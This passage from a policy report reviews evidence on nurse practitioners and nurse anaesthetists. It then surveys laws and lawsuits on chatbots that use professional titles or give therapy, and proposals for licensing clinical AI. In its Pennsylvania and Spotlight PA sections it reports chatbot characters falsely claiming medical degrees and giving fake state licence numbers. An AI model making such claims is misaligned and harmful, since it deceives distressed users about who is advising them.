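Hannenberg also pointed out that after the opt-out, the odds of death rose by about 6% for patients of nurses working alone and fell by 20% for patients of teams of nurses and anaesthesiologists. The rise was not statistically significant. His strongest objection is that anaesthesia kills about one patient in 200,000 to 300,000, so 481,000 cases would include about two such deaths, far too few to support a conclusion. That objection applies equally to his own claim that nurses' results were getting worse.

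The 2014 Cochrane systematic review *Physician anaesthetists versus nurse anaesthetists for surgical patients* found six non-randomised studies covering 1.56 million patients. The studies' results conflicted and could not be combined because their designs differed too much. Four of the studies had funding that could have influenced them. The reviewers concluded that they could make "no definitive statement" about which kind of care was better.

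Each profession treats the lack of evidence as support for its own side. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Nurse anesthetist care not equal to physician anesthesiologist-led care* (2014) presented Cochrane's finding as a failure to show that nurses are as safe as physicians. *Get the Facts*, from the nurses' association (AANA), quotes Dulisse and Cromwell's failure to find harm. In the society's *ASA Task Force Chair Pens Piece Exposing the Truth About Opt-Out States* (2026), Michael Beck calls the opt-out a "failed experiment that undermines patient safety," but he also says that nearly all states require some oversight of nurse anaesthetists whatever the federal rule. If so, the opt-out removed little supervision, so it is harder to blame for any harm.

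Governors mostly opted out to improve access, but the evidence that this worked is poor. HealthDay's *Opt Out Doesn't Increase Access to Anesthesia Care* (2017) describes a study by Sun and colleagues, which found that patients did not travel shorter distances for common procedures. Mathias (2017) reported another study that found little or no effect on access and an 8.7% rise in the cost of inpatient surgery. Unsupervised nurses probably did not cause that rise, since the opt-out barely changed staffing and Medicare pays the same for anaesthesia whoever gives it.

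### Midwives and prescribing psychologists

The main result for midwifery comes from a 2017 study by Markowitz and colleagues, cited by Ahn, which linked wider practice authority to fewer caesarean sections. Avoiding unnecessary caesareans is a benefit, but delaying a necessary one can injure or kill a baby. The caesarean rate cannot distinguish the two cases, and serious birth injuries are so rare that a study would need a very large number of births to detect a change.

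Psychologists' right to prescribe is harder to study with this method because so few states allow it that one unusual state could determine the result. Alexander and Schnell's findings suggest that more prescribers may help where psychiatrists are scarce. But those findings concern NPs, whose training covers general medicine, so they cannot show whether a psychologist would recognise a dangerous drug interaction or a physical illness that resembles depression.

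### Access, quality and the harms that averages hide

The studies agree most on access to primary care and mental health treatment, where NP independence tends to bring more check-ups, more visits to NPs by people with several illnesses, and more antidepressants for people on low incomes. Fitzpatrick and colleagues, however, found almost no gains after adjustment. Anaesthesia may differ because an operation also needs a surgeon and an operating theatre, which nurse independence does not supply.

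The better-designed studies have conflicting results on quality. Traczynski and Udalova found fewer emergency visits among some patients, while Ahn found slightly more overall. Alexander and Schnell found better self-reported mental health, while Ahn found it slightly worse. The studies covered reforms from different periods, and states that reformed early may have had more people without care, as in the invented state with 4,000 untreated patients. There is less evidence on cost, and the 8.7% rise after the anaesthesia opt-out is weak evidence about NPs in primary care.

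Harm to a small share of patients is also hard to detect in statewide averages. Chan and Chen found that NPs in emergency departments increased preventable hospitalisations by 20%. If a law moved 5% of a state's emergency patients from physicians to NPs, a 20% increase among those patients would raise the statewide rate by only 1%, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. Rarer harms are even harder to detect. If anaesthesia deaths had doubled in Dulisse and Cromwell's data, there would have been about two more deaths, alongside thousands of deaths from other causes among surgical patients.

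## Reserved titles and reserved acts applied to chatbots

Legislators and regulators have begun to apply rules on protected titles and reserved acts to AI systems, restricting both what a system may claim to be and what it may do. A chatbot that calls itself a doctor breaks a title rule even if it gives no medical advice. One that claims no qualification but diagnoses depression and recommends a drug may break an act rule. Some of the new laws contain both kinds of rule, and Pennsylvania's lawsuit against a chatbot company uses evidence about a title to support a claim about an act.

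### Titles in California, Oregon and Washington

California had long made it a crime for unlicensed people to use words or letters implying that they held a health care licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the same terms "in the advertising or functionality" of the product. The bill therefore covers a company that advertises its chatbot as a "doctor" and one whose chatbot uses the title partway through a conversation. It also bans any wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

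Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, so a chatbot with many users could quickly accumulate violations. The relevant licensing board enforces the law and can seek an injunction. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists its sponsors as a union, SEIU California, and the state's main physicians' association. The law does not limit the medical advice a chatbot may give, as long as the chatbot does not misrepresent who is giving it.

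Concern about jobs prompted Oregon's law. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that a technology company had announced a $9-an-hour AI program that could take over work from nurses paid ten times as much. Travis Nelson, a state representative and nurse, responded with a bill to stop any "nonhuman" entity from using the title "nurse".

The state Senate narrowed the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025). The amended version lists eight titles, including registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant, but not the word "nurse" by itself. A product called an "AI nurse" would therefore seem to comply, unless another part of Oregon's nursing law forbids the name. The governor signed the bill in June 2025, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. Washington's bill does cover "nurse" alone, along with any other words or signs suggesting that a machine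 is a nurse, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2155* (2026). Nobody testified against the bill, and the legislature passed it in February 2026 by 87 votes to 8 in the House and 46 to 2 in the Senate.

None of this affects the work that worried Oregon's nurses, because the $9 program can still do it under another name.

Nursing leaders object to the "AI nurse" label on other grounds. Marc Benoy, a hospital's chief nursing information officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why leaders are pushing back on ‘AI nurse’ label* that giving software a professional's title can mislead patients and "confuse accountability". Jared Houck, who holds the same post at another hospital, disagreed and called the term "imperfect shorthand". He compared it to an aircraft's autopilot, which passengers trust while knowing the pilot remains responsible.

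Houck's comparison works only if a nurse is watching. Patients can tell from the title "AI nurse" that they are dealing with software, but they may still assume that someone has tested it as a nurse is tested, or that a board could discipline whoever is responsible. The bereaved families who spoke to Leng in England described a similar danger in the title "physician associate".

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

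Character.AI is a website and app where users create characters for other people to talk to. Pennsylvania sued its owner, Character Technologies, on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

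The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether she could judge if medication might help, and she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she claimed a licence there too and supplied a false number.

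Although most of these facts concern a title, the state's legal claim concerns an act. The state alleges that the company engaged in the unlawful practice of medicine by letting the character pose as a licensed doctor when talking to the public. It relies on the Medical Practice Act, which is decades old, as the law firm Duane Morris points out in *No AI Law, No Problem*. The statute lets the medical board seek an injunction without showing that anyone suffered harm.

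Because of that choice of statute, the court must decide whether a company practises medicine when a character that a user created offers an assessment. That is harder than deciding whether Emilie's claims were false. If Emilie had answered that she was software with no licence, the state would have had only thin evidence of medical practice: the remark about depression and the offer to assess it. Pennsylvania's medical board has asked a court to decide, whereas North Carolina's dental board sent its own warning letters to teeth whiteners.

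The problem extends beyond Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter at the news organisation Spotlight PA gave lists of symptoms to ten popular companion and role-play chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. The test was too small to show how often any of these systems makes false claims.

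Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Disney has made an opening bid for certain assets, other buyers may try to outbid it, and the court scheduled a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December. Federal bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company but generally lets a state keep enforcing its regulatory laws, so the filing does not by itself end Pennsylvania's case.

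Forty attorneys general have also told the bankruptcy court what conditions they want a buyer to meet, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these include removing characters that pose as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy. Their notice, dated 14 October, still described Pennsylvania's claim as an allegation. If a buyer removes the characters or closes the service, the court may never have to decide whether a chatbot's owner can practise medicine.

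### Illinois bans the act of therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, goes further than a title rule. Section 20 forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". A company could therefore break the law even if its chatbot openly describes itself as software.

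The same section lists four things that a therapist may not allow AI to do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication is a broad category that includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The ban on detecting emotions is also broad, because it applies even when the therapist reviews the result. A therapist may apparently approve a treatment plan drafted by AI, but may not use software that listens to a session and warns that the client sounds suicidal. It is hard to see why the warning would be the more dangerous of the two, since the therapist could check it by asking the client.

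Section 15 still allows AI to schedule appointments, process bills and draft messages about practical arrangements. AI may also prepare therapy notes, analyse anonymised data on clients' progress and find outside services for a client. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the system produces. If AI is to record or transcribe a session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain specific consent. Accepting a company's general terms of use does not count as consent.

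After a hearing, the state's professional regulation department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, based partly on the harm done. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that "do not purport to offer therapy".

The Act's list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else authorised to provide therapy "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so the Act's limits on therapists' use of AI apply to psychologists but do not seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, section 20 would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators can hardly have intended.

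### Nevada and the states that followed

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025, regulates titles and acts separately. One subsection covers what a company or its system may claim, and the next covers what the system may do.

| | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Bans therapy services unless a licensed professional conducts them | Bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional care if a human gave it |
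| Claims | Bans advertising or offering such services | Bans any suggestion that a system can provide professional mental health care, or is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor |
| Therapists' own use of AI | Administration, notes, progress data, and treatment plans that the therapist approves | Administration only, including session notes that the therapist checks |
| Schools | No separate rule | Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers |
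| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per violation; professional discipline for therapists who misuse AI |

Nevada is stricter than Illinois with therapists and probably more lenient with general-purpose assistants. A company that sells a chatbot for every kind of task has not obviously programmed it "specifically" for therapy, even if many people confide in it. That wording will be hard to apply when a developer trains a general assistant to respond well to people in distress, because a regulator would have to decide how much of this training makes it a therapy product. Illinois's ban has no equivalent wording and refers only to the service provided.

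Nevada's title rule applies to people as well. Nobody may use the title "therapist", "psychotherapist" or "counselor" to suggest that they are qualified to provide professional mental health care unless they hold a state credential.

Counts of the states with such laws depend on which laws are included. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. About two weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, counted six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Moen counts laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, a wider category than bans. Utah's 2025 law, for example, permits mental health chatbots but imposes disclosure and privacy duties on them. Moen also leaves out any law whose official text he could not read,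 which may explain why Colorado, Maine or both are missing.

Another group of laws covers companion chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users and often have a personality. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found twelve states with such laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. The laws commonly ban misrepresenting licensed professional services and require disclosure that the user is talking to AI, safeguards for minors and procedures for crises. These are mostly rules about claims and safeguards, so counting them as therapy bans would greatly overstate how many states have reserved the act of therapy.

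California may move from restricting the titles chatbots use to restricting the acts they perform. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) described a bill by State Senator Steve Padilla that would let AI support clinicians and handle administration but bar it from practising psychotherapy. California was not on Ruder's list two months later.

### Robot lawyers, a lawsuit and an authorised firm

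Law practice has the same two kinds of rule, and three cases show different ways of applying them to AI.

DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming without evidence that its service works like a real lawyer. Under the order, DoNotPay could make the claim again if its product passed testing, whereas an unlicensed person may not use a protected title however skilled they are.

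In *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Illinois in 2026, the insurer alleges that ChatGPT performed a reserved act, the practice of law, without a license. The insurer had settled a disability claim with a woman who later tried to reopen the case, and it alleges that ChatGPT advised her and drafted her court papers. The insurer is her opponent in court and objects to the cost of answering her filings. But unlicensed-practice rules exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, and she may have valued help that she could not otherwise get.

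England reserves much less legal work for lawyers than American states do. Anybody there may give legal advice for a fee, although only authorised people may conduct litigation or carry out a few other activities, and "solicitor" is a protected title. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's work, the client must approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law, an area where language models are prone to invent precedents.

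The regulator therefore authorised a firm rather than an AI model, which avoids the question of what licensing a model would involve. Garfield's permission sets a role boundary by specifying the act (debt claims), the setting (small claims), the degree of independence (client approval at each step) and who answers for the result (the solicitors). The therapy bans mainly specify the act. One weakness of Garfield's arrangement is that the client who approves each step may know too little law to judge well whether a letter is correct.

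### Where the line breaks

Professional law has traditionally separated general information from advice about one person's problem. In *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court let an author keep selling a book of instructions and forms for avoiding probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The book gave every reader the same text, and the author had no relationship with any of them. A chatbot can start with the same kind of general information and adapt it to one person within a few messages, and the change can go unnoticed.

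The table applies the wording of the California, Nevada and Illinois laws to five invented products. A court could read some of these provisions differently.

| Product | California title rule | Nevada | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general assistant lists the symptoms of depression | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed as educational material |
| The same assistant questions a sad user and writes a four-week plan, claiming no title | Allowed | Probably allowed, since nobody built it specifically for therapy | Unclear |
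| A role-play psychiatrist quotes a licence number | Probably banned | Banned if the company knowingly caused the claim | Depends on whether the character also treats the user |
| A "wellness coach" app provides a full course of talking therapy | Allowed | Probably banned | Unclear, because the company would call it self-help |
| AI drafts a treatment plan that a therapist approves | Allowed | Probably banned | Probably allowed |

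A chatbot marketed as a "wellness coach" shows how a rule about acts can become a rule about titles in practice. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a company might escape the ban by changing only its marketing, though an interactive chatbot may not count as "materials." Nevada's self-help exception is narrower. It covers advertisements and statements about self-help products but does not clearly cover a system built to do a therapist's work.

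Role-play complicates title rules because fiction often includes characters with licensed jobs. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a doctor in a story has not been deceived when it answers as one. In Spotlight PA's test, a Replika character at first said it could not give advice and suggested a health care provider. It gave a false licence number only after the reporter had told it that it was a doctor. Talkie, by contrast, already offered a character named Dr. Jenna, with more than 37,000 "connectors", so its users had not given her the title themselves. A sensible rule would probably treat a character's sincere-sounding answer about its licence as a real claim, even inside a story, since few stories need a licence number for a particular state.

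Title rules leave a larger gap for general assistants. ChatGPT claimed no licence in Spotlight PA's test, so a title rule would not have applied. Yet Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that he says was dangerous, inaccurate and often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that it led him to put off seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If his account is correct, he was harmed by relying on the advice, and a truthful statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor might not have prevented that.

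Ontario's first controlled act, telling people which disease is causing their symptoms, fits chatbots better than the American rules do because it does not depend on what the speaker claims to be. But it applies only to people providing health care, and a company could argue that a general assistant does not do that. If a legislature removed this condition, the law would also cover a friend who says that a rash looks like eczema, so it would need another way to distinguish companies from friends, such as whether they charge for the service or operate at scale.

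### Access, and the reply to it

The main argument against the therapy bans is that they take help away from people who have no other source of it. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could "prematurely deny residents access to a new form of safe and effective treatment". This resembles the case for letting nurse practitioners work independently, in that even a chatbot somewhat worse than a therapist could help people who would otherwise have nobody.

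The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) campaigned for the ban. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* says that unregulated platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Social workers have an interest in keeping therapy for licensed professionals, and the association openly cites the integrity of the profession as well as public safety, but its point about accountability is still a good one. A client can report a careless therapist to a board that may end the therapist's career, while a user harmed by a chatbot may have to sue a company that, like Character Technologies, is bankrupt.

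Reason's argument also assumes that the treatment is safe and effective, which has yet to be shown. By the time many states widened nurse practitioners' powers, randomised trials supported their care. Even good average results for a chatbot could hide serious harm to a small number of suicidal users. Some users might also give up a human therapist for a free chatbot, which would then replace better care as well as fill gaps.

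Nevada's ban may not prevent much unsupervised use. Because it covers systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care, it removes products whose makers set out to provide therapy and could have tested them for that purpose. Users in distress may then turn to general assistants, which nobody designed or tested as a treatment. Illinois's wording could cover general assistants too, but only if the state is willing to fine companies for ordinary conversations about sadness, and that would restrict access much further.

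Rules that reserve titles avoid most of this conflict, because users lose no help when a chatbot is barred from giving a false licence number. This may partly explain why no one testified against Washington's bill. Rules that reserve acts need evidence about what happens to users with and without the service, and a complete ban makes that evidence hard to collect. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption to the state's therapy law, on the ground that studies with suitable safeguards can advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection.

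## Licensing an AI system: who would grant a role and on what test

A government that wants to let AI do some medical work has to decide who grants permission and what test a system must pass first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does part of this job by reviewing, as medical devices, software that diagnoses or treats disease. Since 2022, doctors, lawyers and think tanks have proposed licensing AI systems more the way states license clinicians, and several of them borrow openly from the rules for nurse practitioners (NPs).

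### The device route and what it exempts

A company that makes diagnostic software asks the FDA to clear it for a stated use, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks.

A general model has no single use for a regulator to clear, because the same model can interpret a laboratory result, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a worried patient. Testing it on one task gives little evidence of how well it does the others. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because one company may build the model, a second may adapt it for medicine and a third may add a plug-in. The device route works best when a single manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, according to a summary of the article by Penn LDI, a health policy institute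 at the University of Pennsylvania.

Dattani (2025) writes in *From Software to Practitioner* that general models probably meet the legal definition of a medical device but remain largely unregulated. The definition depends on a product's intended purpose, so it is awkward to enforce against a company that sells a general-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims.

Congress took some clinical software out of the FDA's reach in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software avoids device regulation if it meets four criteria:

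- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations;
- it lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA reissued this guidance on 29 January 2026, about three weeks after the previous version. Software that gives a professional one specific answer instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) linked the January changes to the administration's emphasis on deregulation.

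The concession lets software predict a patient's future risk of heart disease without FDA review, but not the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act quickly has no time to check the basis for the software's output, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, grows under time pressure. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers still counts as a device.

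A program that suggests renewing blood-pressure tablets to a physician, and shows its reasons, can therefore avoid device regulation. The exemption depends on a qualified person making the decision, so it does not cover a program that advises the patient directly. By the same reasoning, it would not cover a system meant to work alone, such as one that issues the renewal itself.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency proposed judging each device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported that structure in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the agency to refine it. The FDA received more than 500 comments,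 according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States have traditionally regulated the practice of medicine, while the FDA has regulated the products doctors use. An AI system that prescribes is both a medical product and a practitioner of medicine.

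### Three proposals that treat AI as a clinician

Morrell and colleagues would keep the FDA in charge and have it also assign a level of oversight when it reviewed an autonomous product. The levels are modelled on full, reduced and restricted practice for nurse practitioners. Their example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. At the independent level, it would work without a physician. At the collaborative level, a physician at the practice would write a protocol and switch functions on or off, and might review every tenth prescription and all those for children. At the supervisory level, a physician would approve every diagnosis and prescription before it took effect.

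The level of oversight would depend first on how serious the patient's condition is. Products for non-serious conditions could work independently, those for serious conditions would need at least a collaborative protocol, and those for critical conditions would always need supervision. Better evidence would justify lighter oversight, and a product trained on unrepresentative patients might need more. Setting oversight this way is more principled than requiring a fixed number of hours, as states do for new NPs. Morrell and colleagues admit, however, that they have no system for weighing these considerations against one another.

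The proposal calls for physician involvement partly because the existing reporting system misses most incidents. The FDA estimates that it receives reports of only 0.5% of incidents with medical devices, and patients often cannot tell that a product has made a mistake. But the proposal assumes that a physician will be available almost everywhere the products are used. Some of the places that most need autonomous AI have no physician, the same problem rural nurses face when they look for a collaborating physician.

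Bressman and colleagues propose a full licence. The table sets out their comparison with human clinicians, as Penn LDI reproduced it.

| Stage | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accredited degree, national examinations and supervised training | National examinations for AI, then a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function |
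| Credentialing | A hospital decides which procedures the clinician may perform there | A hospital committee decides which licensed functions to allow, tracks results and can switch the system off |
| Continuing checks | Continuing education and periodic tests | A yearly retest on updated benchmarks, and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board can fine the clinician, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence | A board can order a patch or added safeguards, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence |

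Credentialing is a useful addition to device clearance. A hospital with unusual patients could refuse to let a model interpret scans there, even if the model were licensed to do so anywhere. Bressman and colleagues would ideally give overall control to a new federal board. The FDA could still assess systems before use, so developers would not have to apply in all 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

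Under their liability rule, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the system performs higher-risk functions or operates under a restricted licence. Developers would be liable for functions that the system performs with more autonomy. A developer might therefore prefer a supervised licence even where supervision adds little safety, because the clinician and the institution would bear the legal risk.

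Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, concentrate on systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman described how their licence would work in an interview with Penn LDI, using a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which physicians must pass, and any relevant specialty examinations. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
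2. It treats a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases.
3. If it performs adequately, it receives a licence for a defined role in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout. The AI hands over any case that looks serious or falls outside its role.

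Bergman argues that AI which only helps existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see. Only systems that work with little or no supervision would add enough capacity. But a clinic without physicians has nobody on site to review cases in the second step, so physicians elsewhere would have to review them, probably from records the AI had written.

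Testing each system locally is still a strength of the proposal. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute is a think tank that drafts bills for state legislators. Its *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), revised in August 2026, would create a new type of health care provider and license the company that operates an AI service. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association that publishes model bills for legislators, posted a draft with nearly the same text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which its members had yet to adopt.

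Each licence has a class and a level of autonomy. Class A covers clinical services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice instead of FDA clearance. Class B covers FDA-cleared systems, and Class C covers therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis. The required level of autonomy, from L1 to L3, depends on what the AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is.

| Condition | AI gives information | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
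|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence | No licence, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | No licence | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | L1 if people rely on it in place of clinical judgment | L2 | L3 |

A company whose AI renewed prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets on its own would need an L3 licence. At L2 and L3, a system could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. A chatbot that only advised patients to stay on the tablets would need no state licence, although the FDA's guidance treats software that advises patients as a device.

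Every new licence would normally be provisional for at least two years. During that time the state could confine the service to certain counties, limit how many patients it serves or require physicians to review a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. The company could apply to end the provisional period early if the results were clearly good enough.

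A deadline for the state and an automatic provisional licence weaken these safeguards. The state would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the requirements. That licence would last for up to 90 days or until the state decided. An understaffed agency could thus let a system treat patients before anyone had assessed it.

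The limits on location and patient numbers would also not apply to patients who consent and whom a physician certifies as having a high need. These include people who are terminally ill, have several chronic conditions or cannot see a suitable clinician in time. They may have the most to gain from a new service, but an error could also be most dangerous for them.

### Congress or the states

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval. The state would have to authorise a system and the FDA would have to clear it, so either could prevent it from prescribing.

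The main argument for federal control is that developers and patients would otherwise face different rules in every state. In a STAT News opinion article (2026), Bergman counted more than 250 bills on clinical AI in at least 47 states. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department, funded by developers' fees. States would have to accept the office's certification of an AI system's competence but could still regulate scope of practice, supervision and insurance coverage.

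This division might not produce much uniformity. NPs already have national certification, and the states still disagree about what NPs may do alone. If states kept control over an AI system's scope, one state could let a certified system renew prescriptions while its neighbour required a physician to approve each one.

The Cicero Institute argues that the practice of medicine is a matter for the states and that delay harms people who cannot get care. States can also try different rules and compare the results. But under its bill, a state would generally have to license a company that already holds full authorisation for a similar service in another state, unless that state's rules protected patients materially less. Companies could therefore apply first in the most lenient state whose rules passed that test.

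Class A has a further legal problem. The bill classifies an AI service as a professional service instead of a device, but a state cannot change the federal definition of a device. Under its own terms, the bill does not authorise anything that federal law prohibits, so a company could hold a valid state licence and still face action by the FDA.

### What an exam score licenses

Bressman and Bergman both begin with examinations, which AI models are very good at. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models' medical knowledge did not necessarily help the people who consulted them. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history, and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

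Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also tested the models alone and with another AI model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
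| AI "patients" consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

In a trial that ran from August to October 2024, people who used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ were no better at choosing the level of care than people who used their normal methods, and they were worse at naming conditions. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the trial's percentages are a poor estimate of how people would do today.

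The reasons for the gap may still apply after the percentages are out of date. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People also often failed to choose the right condition from the suggestions they received. Small changes in wording could also change the models' answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

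The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm that conversation does. The models working alone received the whole case in writing, which no real patient provides. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed more conditions than the 1.33 people named on average would have had an advantage. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone really ill might describe them better or, if frightened, worse.

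Exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions, in the style of medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. AI "patients" were not a good substitute for people either. Unlike real people, in most cases they either always chose the right level of care or never did.

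The user's training also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who could consult a model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those who could not. Students may be better than the public at judging which symptoms to mention and which suggestions are plausible. A licence for clinicians to use a model should therefore not automatically cover patients.

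Interviewing is a separate skill that examiners can test. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with medical trainees and psychiatric experts in simulated consultations. The best models matched or beat the experts in ratings of empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but scored lower for interviewing (3.72 compared with 4.25). Trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of competence. Since the patients were simulated, the results may not hold for real patients.

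An exam score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer a medical question when someone has already gathered the facts. It could help justify a role advising clinicians who take the history themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can see patients alone. Examiners can infer more from a human candidate's score because the candidate has also spent years in supervised training. A model can have the same knowledge without having learned to notice that a patient has left something out.

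A median score is also easy for the strongest models to reach, since models already achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Bergman's plan would therefore have to rely mainly on the supervised period to separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

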